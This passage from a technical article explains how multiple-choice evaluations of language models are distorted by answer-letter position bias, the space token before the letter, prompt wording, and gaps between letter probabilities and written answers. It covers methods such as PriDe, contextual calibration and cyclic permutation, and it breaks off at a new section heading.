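The model chooses A both times, so it gets the second version wrong. The odds of 7 to 3 in favour of the letter A outweigh the odds of 3 to 2 in favour of Mercury.

The geometric mean of each letter's probabilities over the two orders recovers the prior:

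```
A: sqrt(0.778 × 0.609) = 0.688
B: sqrt(0.222 × 0.391) = 0.295
prior of A = 0.688 / (0.688 + 0.295) = 0.70
```

This is exact apart from rounding. The odds of A over B are 7/3 × 3/2 in one order and 7/3 × 2/3 in the other. Multiplying them cancels the beliefs, 3/2 and 2/3, and leaves 7/3 squared, whose square root is 7/3. Averaging the probabilities 0.78 and 0.61 would give 0.69, slightly below the correct 0.70.

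The same method works with more options. Over a full set of cyclic orders, each letter stands beside every option once. The logarithms of the beliefs therefore add up to the same total for every letter:

```
average of log P(letter) over the orders = log prior(letter) + constant
```

The constant is the same for all letters, so a softmax over these averages gives the prior. PriDe estimates it on a few questions and then applies it to the others:

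1. Run a small sample of the questions, such as 5%, in every cyclic order.
2. Estimate the prior for each of these questions, and average the results.
3. Run each remaining question once, divide each letter's probability by its average prior, and rescale the results to sum to one.

In the second order of the example, dividing 0.61 by 0.7 and 0.39 by 0.3 gives 0.87 and 1.30. After rescaling, the values are 0.40 for Venus and 0.60 for Mercury, so the corrected choice is Mercury. The procedure can be done without knowing the right answers. With four options and a 5% sample, it takes an average of 1.15 runs per question, compared with 4 for cyclic permutation.

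On ARC-Challenge, PriDe with a 5% sample lowered RStd by an average of 5.6 and raised accuracy by 1.3 points. Cyclic permutation lowered RStd by 8.6 and raised accuracy by 5.7 points, but took more than three times as much compute. PriDe mostly changed low-confidence answers. It didn't lower RStd for every model; on MMLU, Llama 2 70B's rose from 4.1 to 5.7.

Correcting for a model's letter preference matters more when another method relies on the letter probabilities. In *Option-ID Based Elimination For Multiple Choice Questions*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) removed every option whose letter had a below-average log-probability, then asked the question again. On arithmetic questions where the right answer was always A, this raised Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy from 92.9% to 98.9%. When the right answers were placed at random letters, it lowered accuracy from 74.2% to 65.1%, probably because the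 model's letter preference now caused the method to remove right answers. When they applied PriDe before removing options, accuracy was 85.3%.

### When the independence assumption fails

PriDe assumes that the prior doesn't depend on the order or content of the options, and that the belief in an option doesn't depend on its letter or place. This assumption can't be tested with two options, because some prior and belief will fit any pair of observed probabilities exactly. It can be tested with four, because the four cyclic orders give 12 independent probabilities and PriDe has only six parameters to fit them, three for the prior and three for the beliefs.

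The model's belief can change with the order of the options. In a causal language model, reading "Mercury" after "Venus" may produce a different internal state from reading it before "Venus". An option such as "all of the above" also changes meaning when it moves to the top of the list.

The prior can differ between questions too, but PriDe uses the same average for all questions outside the sample. Suppose the model has no letter preference on a two-option question and gives the right answer, A, a probability of 0.6. Dividing by an average prior of 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B, then rescaling, lowers A to 0.39, so the correction turns a right answer into a wrong one. Zheng and colleagues found that a prior from one subject area still reduced bias in another, but accuracy could fall slightly when the areas were very different. Since solved examples in the prompt can change the bias, an evaluator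 should estimate the prior with the same examples that the test uses.

If the assumption held exactly and PriDe used each question's own prior, a model would choose the same content in every order of the options. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) found that PriDe left the share of questions with order-dependent answers almost unchanged, but could not determine how much of this came from varying priors, errors in estimating them, or beliefs that change with the order.

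### How often answers change and where they land

Ok and colleagues separate two things that a single bias score combines. They ask each question in all its cyclic orders and say that it flips if the model's chosen content changes. The flip rate is the share of questions that flip. If a question doesn't flip, the chosen content moves through all the letters, so its answers fall once on each. Only flipping questions can make the overall letter counts uneven, which leads to an exact formula:

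```
SD of the letter shares over all answers
  = flip rate × SD of the letter shares over the flipping questions' answers
```

SD is the standard deviation, and the last term is the positional skew. Two invented models show why the separate numbers matter:

| | Flip rate | Letter shares on flipping questions (A, B, C, D) | Letter shares overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 60% | 30%, 25%, 25%, 20% | 28%, 25%, 25%, 22% |
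| Model Y | 15% | 45%, 25%, 25%, 5% | 28%, 25%, 25%, 22% |

Both models have the same overall bias, but X changes its answer on most questions with only a slight preference for A, while Y rarely changes its answer but strongly prefers A when it does. If RStd is computed from balanced orders, it is similarly the flip rate multiplied by the spread of recalls among the questions that flip.

The team used letter scoring to evaluate 41 open models on 12 tests. The flip rate fell steeply as accuracy rose, with a rank correlation of −0.95. Flips were most common where the two leading options had similar probabilities. The skew depended more on the model's letter prior, and answers that flipped tended to move to the letters the prior favoured.

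Ok and colleagues then compared PriDe with a method from *Unveiling Selection Biases* (2024), which asks each question in one order and again in reverse, then multiplies each option's two probabilities. These are the averages on tests with at least three options:

| Method | Accuracy gap between best and worst letter | Model pairs that change rank with the order | Change in accuracy | Change in questions with the same wrong answer in every order |
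|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7 points | 15.4% | | |
| PriDe | 9.6 points | 15.4% | +0.5 points | +0.3 points |
| Order and reversal | 8.2 points | 10.6% | +2.8 points | +6.2 points |
| PriDe, then both orders | 5.3 points | 10.6% | +2.9 points | +6.6 points |

PriDe mainly lowered the skew, whereas using the reversed order removed about a third of the flips. Both narrowed the gap between letters by similar amounts, but only reversal made the ranking of models more stable. With reversal, models also gave the same wrong answer in every order more often, so a lower flip rate alone is not evidence of better answers.

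Reversing the options swaps A with D and B with C. A preference that declines steadily from A to D cancels across the two orders because every option gets the same total boost. A preference for the outer letters (A and D) over the inner ones (B and C) remains, since an outer option is still an outer option after reversal. On average, about half of a model's preference did not cancel, which partly explains why PriDe still helped.

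Reasoning before answering can also make a model's accuracy depend less on which letter is correct, while its answers still change with the option order almost as often. In Hanna and Feng's experiment on MMLU, reasoning lowered Llama 3.1 8B's RStd from 5.6 to 0.8, but the flip rate only fell from 54.7% to 53.3%.

### Model size and step-by-step reasoning

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the test of fixing the right answer at each letter with newer models. They graded the letters that the models wrote. The table gives the difference in MMLU accuracy between each model's best and worst letter, in percentage points:

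| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer, five examples | Step by step, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 |

For comparison, LLaMA-30B had a gap of 27 points in 2023. Li and colleagues conclude that larger models have much less position bias. The results for direct answers only weakly support this, since Qwen3-235B has a larger gap than Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4 is no better than Qwen3-32B. Step-by-step reasoning had a more consistent effect, lowering the gap for every model in the table except GPT-5.2. Qwen3-1.7B's gap of 57 points with five examples suggests that the examples can add bias, perhaps because some letters were correct more often in them.

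The gaps were often larger in other languages, even with step-by-step reasoning. GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points in Chinese, and Qwen3-32B had a gap of 29.5 points in Arabic. DeepSeek-V3.2 had less bias in English when Li and colleagues turned on its thinking mode, which produces much longer reasoning.

Step-by-step reasoning can also strengthen position bias. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested four models of 8 or 9 billion parameters on economic choices. Reasoning increased the estimated position bias in three of them, from 0.17 to 2.63 in Llama 3.1. In Qwen3, it reversed the direction of the bias and made it stronger.

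*More Thinking, More Bias* (2026) found that a model's position bias was greater on questions where it reasoned for longer. According to a summary on the site NeuronFeed, this was true in 12 of 13 setups after allowing for accuracy. DeepSeek-R1's bias score was 0.019 overall, but 0.071 on the quarter of questions with the longest reasoning. This is compatible with the results of Li and colleagues, because reasoning may lower a model's average bias while leaving more of it on the questions that take the most reasoning.

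When a model answers nearly every question correctly, moving the correct answer can reveal little bias toward particular letters. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, shuffled the options of 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test. GPT-5 scored 98.8% before and 98.7% after, and five answers changed between right and wrong. Two small models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 changed between right and wrong on 25% to 30% of questions, but their accuracy hardly changed because the changes were about equally common in each direction.

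Equal accuracy before and after a shuffle doesn't rule out a letter preference. A model that always answered A would score about 20% both times on five-option questions if the correct answers were spread evenly across the letters. Ku also checked how often the models chose each letter, which is better evidence, and found no significant preference. Some of the small models' answer changes were probably random, because these models often gave different answers when Ku repeated a question with the options in the same order.

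Ok and colleagues show that accuracy limits the flip rate, because a question that flips must produce at least one wrong answer among its cyclic orders. With four options and 95% accuracy over all orders, 5% of the answers are wrong, so at most 20% of the questions can flip. One preregistered analysis from 2026 could detect position bias only when a model's accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. Leading models score above that range on MMLU, so finding no bias may mean only that the test is too easy to reveal it. The lower limit must depend on the method, because Zheng and colleagues found a strong preference in LLaMA-30B at 53% accuracy.

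### The cost of averaging in small models

Small models gain most from averaging, but people often run them because computing power is limited. Khan and colleagues measured this trade-off on Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B, using letter scoring on 300 questions from each of four tests. They asked every question in eight orders, made up of the four cyclic orders and their reversals. The smaller model's answer changed at least once on 77% of the questions, and the larger model's on 55%.

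| Model | Accuracy, one order | Accuracy, average of four orders | Answers that differ between two single orders | Answers that differ between two four-order averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 49.4% | 54.8% | 42% | 19% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 67.4% | 71.2% | 28% | 15% |

The last column compares the average of the four cyclic orders with the average of the four reversed ones. These averages still differ, so averaging over a full cyclic set does not remove all effects of order. The set puts each option under each letter once, but the options mostly keep the same neighbours.

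Averaging four orders means running the model four times. With the same budget, a user could instead store the weights more precisely. Khan and colleagues simulated weights of 3 to 8 bits and compared them with the usual 16. Six-bit weights did not reduce accuracy, and they cut the data that the model reads in each run to 39%, so two runs read less data than one 16-bit run. At 4 bits, the smaller model's accuracy in a single order fell to 35.1%. Averaging four orders raised it only to 47.8%, still below its accuracy in a single 16-bit run. Khan and colleagues therefore recommend using 6-bit weights and then using the remaining budget to average up to four orders.

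A larger model can be a better use of the same computing power. Four runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model require reading about 2.4 billion weights in total, while one run of the larger model requires reading 1.7 billion and scores 12.6 points higher. Averaging makes more sense when the larger model doesn't fit in memory, or when the evaluator wants to measure the small model itself.

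## Changing the wording, the layout and the space before the letter

A model's score on the same questions can change with the order of the options, the instruction, the labels, the order of the prompt's parts, and whether the prompt ends with a space. In *Mind the Gap*, moving that space changed Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on MMLU from 61.5% to 63.9%. Putting brackets around the letters or shuffling the options had a smaller effect.

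### Why "D" and " D" are different tokens

Many tokenizers attach a space to the word that follows it. *BPE tokenizers and spaces before words*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, explains that GPT-2's tokenizer turns each space into a special character before it splits the text, so the space becomes part of the next token. A word at the start of a text therefore gets a different token from the same word later in the text. In Llama 3.1's vocabulary, "D" is token 35 and " D" is token 423, and each has its own logit.

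An evaluator should read " D" if the prompt ends at the colon, and "D" if the prompt already contains the space.

One reason to use the bare letter is that the model only has to copy it from the option labels, which usually start a new line and so have no space before them. One reason to include the space is that the tokenizer produces the space and letter as one token when "Answer: D" appears in ordinary text. A colon followed by a separate space and then a bare letter is presumably rare in training text. Published studies use both forms, and Hugging Face's evaluation package Lighteval treats the space differently from one test to another.

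The literature doesn't make clear whether MMLU used the letter tokens with or without a leading space. Hendrycks and colleagues write that all their prompts end with "Answer: ", including the space, and that they compared the tokens "A", "B", "C" and "D". But *Mind the Gap* lists MMLU among the tests that use the letter token with a leading space. The original code's prompt, as Hugging Face reproduces it, ends at the colon, which agrees with *Mind the Gap*, though a space at the end of a line would be invisible in print. Someone who rebuilt the test from the paper's description alone might therefore use different tokens than its developers did.

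### Accuracy with and without the space

*Mind the Gap* compared the two versions on 15 open models with between 2.7 and 72 billion parameters. The tests were MMLU, ARC-Challenge, ARC-Easy, HellaSwag, OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA, without solved examples. Instruction-tuned models got an instruction to reply in the form "Answer: X", and the evaluators began the reply for them with "Answer:". The X is a placeholder, so the instruction did not point to any one option. These are some of the results:

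| Model | MMLU, bare letter | MMLU, letter with space | TruthfulQA, bare letter | TruthfulQA, letter with space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.3% | 58.0% | 31.0% | 32.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 71.2% | 71.3% | 51.4% | 55.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.5% | 63.9% | 43.9% | 46.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.2% | 76.6% | 57.6% | 67.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 82.3% | 82.6% | 73.6% | 75.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 69.4% | 71.0% | 60.8% | 63.3% |
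| Qwen 2.5 72B | 81.9% | 83.2% | 63.3% | 75.0% |

On MMLU, all 15 models scored higher when the evaluators read the letter with the space before it. The difference was statistically significant for 13 models under McNemar's test, which uses only the questions that a model got right in one version and wrong in the other. A significant difference is not necessarily important here, since one of the 13, GPT Neo 2.7B, scored below the 25% expected from guessing both times. For most models, confidence also matched accuracy more closely with the space.

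The top-scoring model also changed. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct was 0.4 points ahead of Qwen 2.5 72B with the bare letter and 0.6 points behind it with a space before the letter.

The largest gain in the study was 11.7 points, for Qwen 2.5 72B on TruthfulQA, or about 96 of 817 questions. The paper's text attributes this gain to HellaSwag, but its full results show a gain of only 1.3 points there, from 76.7% to 78.0%.

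Larger Llama and Gemma models showed a smaller effect on MMLU but a larger one on TruthfulQA, where Llama 3.1 70B gained almost 10 points and the 8B version only 2. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a large model is safe from the problem just because its MMLU scores barely move.

Adding five solved examples to the prompt reduced Llama 3.1 8B's gain on MMLU from 2.5 to 1.9 points. When the model reasoned step by step before the evaluators read the letter, the gain fell to 0.5 points and was no longer significant. By then the reasoning has usually determined the answer, so the exact form of the last token matters less. The effect also appeared on translated versions of MMLU, where Llama 3.1 8B's gain ranged from 2.3 points in German to 4.3 in Chinese.

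### Brackets, numbers and the order of the parts

The same study tried several other layouts on Llama 3.1 8B, which makes it possible to compare the space with changes that look more substantial. These are MMLU scores without solved examples:

| Layout | Bare letter | Letter with space |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.5% | 63.9% |
| Letters in brackets | 62.1% | 64.2% |
| Numbers instead of letters | 62.2% | 62.2% |
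| Space before each option's label | 61.9% | 63.3% |
| Options in random order (mean of five) | 61.5% | 63.4% |
| Options before the question | 44.5% | 48.0% |

Brackets added less than one point. Numbers gave the same score in both columns because Llama's tokenizer always splits " 1" into a space and a "1", so both versions end in the same token. Llama scored less than two points lower with numbers than with letters preceded by a space, whereas Chinchilla had done poorly with numbers.

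The random orders differed from one another by about one point, much less than the shifts Zheng and colleagues found when they moved every right answer to the same letter. This is because a random shuffle spreads the right answers over all four letters.

The row with a space before each label tests the argument about copying. Gu and colleagues put this space into their OLMES standard so that the label in the list and the answer after "Answer:" are the same token. If the match helped, the space should have raised Llama 3.1 8B's score, but the score fell slightly, from 63.9% to 63.3%. When the answer was the bare letter, the space broke the match, yet the score rose slightly. The differences are small and come from one model, but they suggest that the form of the answer matters more than whether it matches the list.

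Only one layout had a large effect. With the options ahead of the question, accuracy fell by 16 to 17 points.

### What the options are missing when they come first

When the options come before the question, a causal model processes them without access to the question. The hidden states at the option tokens can then reflect how plausible each option is on its own, but not whether it answers the question.

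This explanation is an inference from an experiment by Ok and Lee. Accuracy fell by 14.7 points when they moved a reading passage, not the options, to the end of the prompt. They considered three possible causes for the drop.

One possible explanation was that the format is unfamiliar because training data contains fewer prompts with the passage at the end. If so, instruction-tuned models should have a bigger gap than base models, because their extra training contains more prompts in the usual order. In nine pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, the gaps were nearly the same. Adding five solved examples in the unusual format raised accuracy on that format by only 3.1 points.

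When Ok and Lee asked models to repeat the options, the models did so at least as accurately when the passage came after the options as when it came before them. A long passage after the options therefore doesn't seem to make models forget them.

The remaining explanation was causal attention, and the comparison between architectures supports it. The gap was 2.3 points for Flan-T5, which has an encoder, where every token can attend to the whole prompt, and a decoder that writes the answer. It was 0.02 points for BERT and two similar models, which have only an encoder. Flan-T5 is the more convincing case because it was trained to answer questions. The BERT-type models filled in a masked answer letter, and they may do this too poorly for the layout to matter.

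Causal models also scored almost the same with the passage last as with no passage at all. Ok and Lee then intervened directly, and averaged the results over 21 causal models and four datasets:

| Prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Passage first | 69.3% |
| Passage first, with attention from options to passage blocked | 42.5% |
| Passage last | 54.5% |
| Passage last, with the options' hidden states copied from the passage-first run | 60.5% |
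| Passage last, with the options repeated after it | 62.8% |

Copying the hidden states is the most specific of these tests because it changes only the contents of the options' states. It recovered 6 of the 14.7 points. Repeating the options recovered more and doesn't require access to the model's internals.

Blocking attention had too large an effect to be a clean test. If it had only hidden the passage from the options, accuracy should have fallen to around 54%, the level without a passage. Accuracy fell 12 points below that, so the block must also have disrupted the models in some other way.

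The gap was 6 to 7 points on the two datasets with short passages and more than 20 on the two with long ones. Length can't be the whole reason, because the dataset with the longest passages had a smaller gap (20.8 points) than the one with the next longest (24.8). How much a reader needs the passage to answer the questions probably matters too. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the models still got 86.9% right with the passage last.

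The loss was greatest when the right answer was A (22.4 points) and smallest when it was D (9.9). Ok and Lee point out that D is closest to the passage. A shift in letter preference towards D would produce the same pattern, because a model that guesses D more often loses less when D is right.

Letting the models reason in writing roughly halved the gap, to 7.5 points, and removed 83% of it for a larger Gemini model. The reasoning tokens come after the whole prompt, so the model can compare the options with the passage as it writes them. For the 21 open models, however, both layouts scored lower with reasoning than with letter scoring, so accuracy fell even though the gap narrowed.

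### Early findings on wording

Prompt wording was a known problem before these studies. In 2023 Sclar and colleagues reported that changes in formatting and solved examples could shift accuracy on a single task by as much as 80%. Gu and colleagues cite this result as a reason for their standard. GPT-3's developers used both "Question:" and "Q:" within the same paper.

A remedy from 2021, by Zhao and colleagues, is contextual calibration. It starts from the observation that a prompt can favour one answer before the model has any question to answer. The evaluator measures this by running the prompt with an empty text in place of the question, then divides it out:

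```
corrected p(label) = [ p(label | prompt with question) / p(label | prompt with empty text) ] / S
```

S is the sum of the bracketed ratios over all labels, so the corrected probabilities add up to one. Suppose a prompt for classifying film reviews gives "positive" a probability of 0.8 and "negative" 0.2 when the review is blank. With a real review, it gives "positive" 0.7 and "negative" 0.3. The ratios are 0.7/0.8 = 0.875 and 0.3/0.2 = 1.5, so S is 2.375 and the corrected probability of "negative" is 1.5/2.375 = 0.63. The corrected answer is "negative" because "positive" was less likely with the real review than with the blank one.

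PriDe uses the same division for letters, but estimates the preference from real questions with their options in several orders. Contextual calibration takes less computation, because a single run with an empty text serves for every question. It assumes the preference is the same for an empty text as for a real one, but a model may process a blank question quite differently.

### Prompts that leave the task unclear

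A change of wording can affect a letter's probability in two ways, which a logarithm separates:

```
log P(B) = log M + log p(B | letters)
```

If a new wording halves the letter mass M but keeps the odds between the letters the same, the log-probability of every letter falls by 0.69. The letter distribution stays the same, so the answer does too.

In practice the two tend to go together. Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from prompts that don't state the task. Many studies copied the GPT-3 paper's prompt style, which gives no instruction and no list of permitted answers. With such a prompt, a model may put most of its probability on other text and very little on any permitted answer.

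To test this, they assembled ten minimal prompts and ten prompts with instructions for each of three tasks, drawing on earlier studies and having GPT-4o generate more where they found too few. They ran these prompts on three Llama models in base and instruction-tuned versions. On MMLU, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B averaged 43.6% with minimal prompts and 57.0% with instructions. The standard deviation over the ten prompts fell from 14.4 points to 0.6. The instruction-tuned version also shows what the various remedies add (mean and standard deviation over ten prompts, with letter scoring):

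| Setting | Minimal prompts | Prompts with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 51.2% ± 20.7 | 68.9% ± 0.7 |
| Contextual calibration | 52.0% ± 19.9 | 68.9% ± 0.7 |
| Two solved examples per letter | 66.7% ± 2.4 | 69.4% ± 0.2 |
| Chat markers around the prompt | 47.8% ± 19.9 | 63.5% ± 1.2 |

The minimal prompts had a mean of 51% and a standard deviation of 21 points, so some must have left the model near guessing while others worked well. Adding instructions or solved examples removed nearly all of that variation, while contextual calibration removed almost none. Calibration corrects a steady preference for some letters, but it can't supply task information missing from the prompt. Chat markers, which present the prompt as a user's message, lowered the letter scores in both columns.

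The benefit of instructions was less reliable on tasks where the answers are words. When the base version of Llama 3.2 3B labelled film reviews as positive or negative, it averaged 82.6% with minimal prompts and 77.6% with instructions, and the standard deviation rose from 5.1 to 11.9 points. Instructions lowered accuracy for all the models when they sorted news articles by topic. Pecher and colleagues suspect problems with particular prompts, the dataset and the models themselves.

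Solved examples could also reduce accuracy. With minimal prompts, they lowered Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy on the film reviews to 56.6%. They raised Llama 3.1 8B's average accuracy there from 69.2% to 75.1%, but also raised its standard deviation from 7 points to 20. Examples therefore don't reliably make a base model less sensitive to wording, even though they worked well for the instruction-tuned model on MMLU.

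Using linear probes, Pecher and colleagues also found only marginal differences between minimal prompts and prompts with instructions until the final layers, so a model may have largely computed the answer without turning it into a permitted label. Prompts that gave the permitted answers more weight tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of up to 0.76. Letter mass can therefore serve as a first check on a new prompt, and measuring it requires no answer key. Accuracy still needs to be checked, because Wiegreffe and colleagues found prompts that raised the total probability of the listed answers but lowered accuracy.

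### Why paraphrases shift log-probabilities

Clear prompts still give different numbers when someone rewords them. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer a mathematical account. Take two prompts with the same meaning, and let Δh be the difference between their hidden states at some layer. The gradient, g, measures how strongly the log-probability of the right answer responds to small changes in the hidden state. For a small Δh:

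```
change in log P ≈ g · Δh
|change in log P| ≤ (length of g) × (length of Δh)
```

The second line is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. It is an equality only when Δh points exactly in the direction that changes the log-probability most. With an invented gradient of length 0.02 and a distance of 70, the log-probability could change by up to 1.4, so the probability could grow or shrink about fourfold.

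Liu and Chu measured the distance between prompts with the same meaning and the length of the gradient. They used 12 prompt templates and 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice tests, on 11 language models with at most 4 billion parameters. An image classifier they trained for comparison moved pictures of the same class closer together over most of its layers, but the language models moved prompts with the same meaning farther apart. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance grew from almost 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the last ones. The gradient shrank across the layers, but the product of its length and the distance still rose.

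The log-probability may change little even when the upper bound on its change is high, because two hidden states can be far apart in directions that don't affect the answer. The approximation also holds only for small differences, and 70 may not be small. Two further results make the account more plausible. Within each family of models, those with a lower average bound also scored lower on an existing measure of prompt sensitivity. When Liu and Chu forced the difference to zero at a chosen layer, the models became less sensitive to the wording.

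Reordering the words of the template moved the hidden states further than replacing one word with a synonym. In a comparison on open-ended instructions, typing errors moved them furthest, followed by stray spaces, capitals and punctuation, and then paraphrases. Liu and Chu attribute this to tokenization, since a typing error can break a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces, whereas a paraphrase leaves most tokens unchanged. In the Qwen1.5 and Llama 3.2 families, small models reacted more to changes in the second half of the template and larger ones to changes in the first half, so larger models were not simply more stable.

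Liu and Chu also found that the template accounted for more of the variation in the next token's logit than the question did, in every model except the two smallest versions of GPT-2. Some of this variation probably doesn't affect letter scoring, because a template that raises or lowers all four letters' logits by the same amount leaves the letter distribution unchanged. The analysis doesn't show how much of the variation is of this kind.

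### Fixing the template and reporting the spread

A score is hard to interpret without knowing the prompt that produced it, so the OLMES standard specifies the prompt format. Except in a few tests with their own wording, each question begins with "Question:" and ends with "Answer:". Gu and colleagues chose the five solved examples by hand so that the right answers are spread over the letters. They report that small changes to the wording or examples within these rules hardly affect the scores, but they expect larger effects from using rare symbols as labels or picking examples at random.

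Publishing the exact prompt text matters as much as keeping it the same, because a description in words can leave out the final space. Hugging Face also notes that different programs may put the same five examples in a different order. Mai and Liang publish every raw prompt and prediction behind the MMLU scores on HELM, so readers can check these details. The record should also name the tokens the evaluator compared. For all models, *Mind the Gap* recommends using a single token that contains both the space and the letter. Where a tokenizer has no such token, as with number labels in Llama's, the evaluator has to read the label after a separate space.

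A fixed template makes scores comparable, but a ranking from one template may not hold under another. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 72B were given the same prompt in each comparison, and which model ranked higher still depended on the space before the letter. An evaluator can run several templates and report the mean and standard deviation of the scores, as Pecher and colleagues do with ten templates. When comparing two models, the difference under each template is more useful than two separate averages because it shows whether one model leads under every template.

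The spread depends on which templates are included. For the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, it was 20.7 points across the minimal prompts and 0.7 points across those with instructions, so the spread is informative only when reported with the prompts. Measuring it over ten versions of a prompt that never states the task will exaggerate the uncertainty for anyone who would use a clear prompt.

Running more questions reduces the error from sampling questions but not the effect of the template. At 70% accuracy, the standard error from sampling is about 1.4 points with 1,000 questions and about 0.4 with MMLU's 14,042. Gu and colleagues use a sample of only 1,000 questions for five of their ten tests, since differences in prompt formatting would generally outweigh the extra precision. The computing time saved could be used to test more templates. They also warn that, even with an identical prompt,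 the type of graphics processor and the number of questions it handles at once can change the rounding enough to flip an answer when two letters are almost tied.

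## When the letter and the written answer differ

A chat model's most probable letter can differ from the answer it writes. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) gives an example using a survey question about how much a person worries about being the victim of a terrorist attack. The most probable letter is C, for "Worry a lot", but the model writes "Sure! Here's my response: A. Worry a little".

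Developers train chat models to reply in conversational sentences, so a word such as "Sure" may have most of the probability at the start of a reply. The odds between the letters then describe only the few replies that open with a letter. Suppose "Sure" has a probability of 0.95, C has 0.03 and A has 0.02. Letter scoring picks C with 60%. If the model goes on to answer A in 90% of the replies that open with "Sure", the written answer is usually A:

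```
P(written answer A) = P(A first) + P("Sure" first) × P(A later | "Sure" first)
                    = 0.02 + 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.875
```

On sensitive topics, the model may refuse to answer and start with something like "I don't have personal opinions". Letter scoring still records one of the options as its answer.

The word "A" at the start of a reply can also be mistaken for option A. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "A possible answer could be C". A high letter mass doesn't rule this out.

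These problems were common in early small models. In *A Study on Large Language Models' Limitations in Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, Khatun and Brown (2024) asked 26 open models whether 885 statements were true and told them to reply with only a letter. In 17 of the models, the four letters had a combined probability of about zero. Some of these sums may be too low if Khatun and Brown counted only the letter tokens without a leading space. The written answers were also poor. Thirteen models wrote A almost every time, although A stood for "Yes" and few of the statements were true. When Khatun and Brown shuffled the options, 11 of these 13 models still wrote A, whatever it stood for.

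### Mismatches in six chat models

Wang and colleagues measured how often the two kinds of answer differ. They gave six chat models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families 414 opinion questions from US surveys, with the options in ten different orders. They used four versions of the instruction. One only asked the model to select an option, one asked for a single letter and nothing else, one told it to start with a letter, and one included a sample question and answer.

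To find the option chosen in each written reply, the researchers finetuned a Mistral model on replies they had labelled by hand. Its output matched the human labels on 99% of the replies held back for testing. Searching for a capital letter followed by a full stop matched them on only 55%.

The top-ranked letter differed from the written answer in 66.2% of cases for Llama 2 7B Chat and 13.3% for the 70B version. Two answers picked at random from five options would differ 80% of the time. The 7B model refused to answer about half of the questions, which caused part of the mismatch, but a considerable part remained when refusals were excluded. Stricter instructions reduced the mismatch in five of the six models.

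The sample question, which had placeholder options such as "Option 1" and the answer C, unintentionally biased letter scoring towards C. With this prompt, letter scoring gave C for about 85% of Llama 2 70B's answers, compared with 32% when the instruction was to start with a letter. The written answers were spread more evenly across the options. Changing the sample answer to "A/B/C" moved both the letter scores and the written answers towards A and B, so reading the written answers doesn't remove the influence of an example.

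On MMLU, with the instruction to give only a single letter, the results were:

| Model | Letter and text differ | Accuracy by letter | Accuracy by text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 51.4% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 13.2% | 53.9% | 55.6% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 15.1% | 51.2% | 52.0% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% |
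| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 9.0% | 65.9% | 66.3% |

Letter scoring underrated all six models, and the two smaller Llama models the most. For Mistral 7B v0.1, the two methods' scores were within a point of each other even though the letter and the written answer differed on 15.1% of questions, because the differences mostly cancelled out or were between two wrong answers.

### Written answers when the question changes

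The same group then tested whether written answers are also more stable. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, added typing errors to MMLU questions, swapped words, reordered the options and added new ones. They measured how much each model's answers varied by their entropy:

```
entropy = − sum over answers of (share of answer × log2 of that share)
```

The entropy is 0 if the model always gives the same answer and 1 if it divides its answers equally between two options.

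| Model | Typing errors, letter | Typing errors, text | Reordered options, letter | Reordered options, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.63 | 0.40 | 1.04 | 0.68 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

The written answers varied less than the letter answers in every model except Mistral, whose two answers usually agreed. Gemma's letter and written answers differed most often, on 56.8% of questions, and its MMLU score was 30.2% by letter and 50.8% by text. For Gemma and Llama 2 7B, the written answers also had less selection bias than letter scores corrected with PriDe. When Wang and colleagues added the options "No correct answer", "Refuse" and "I don't know", the letter answers of the Gemma and Llama models changed on up to nearly 70% of questions, far more often than their written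 answers did.

Refusals probably make Llama 2 7B's written answers look more stable than they are, because a model that always refuses has zero entropy and no letter bias. Llama 2 7B refused all 895 of MMLU's questions about moral scenarios, about 6% of the test. Refusals can't explain Gemma's result, because it rarely answered outside the options.

Some of the instability in the letter answers came from reading the wrong token. The Llama 2 models began every reply with a separate space token, and Gemma usually repeated "Answer:" first. Reading the second token for Llama 2 and the third for Gemma made the letter answers slightly more stable, but still less stable than the written answers.

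### Starting the model's reply

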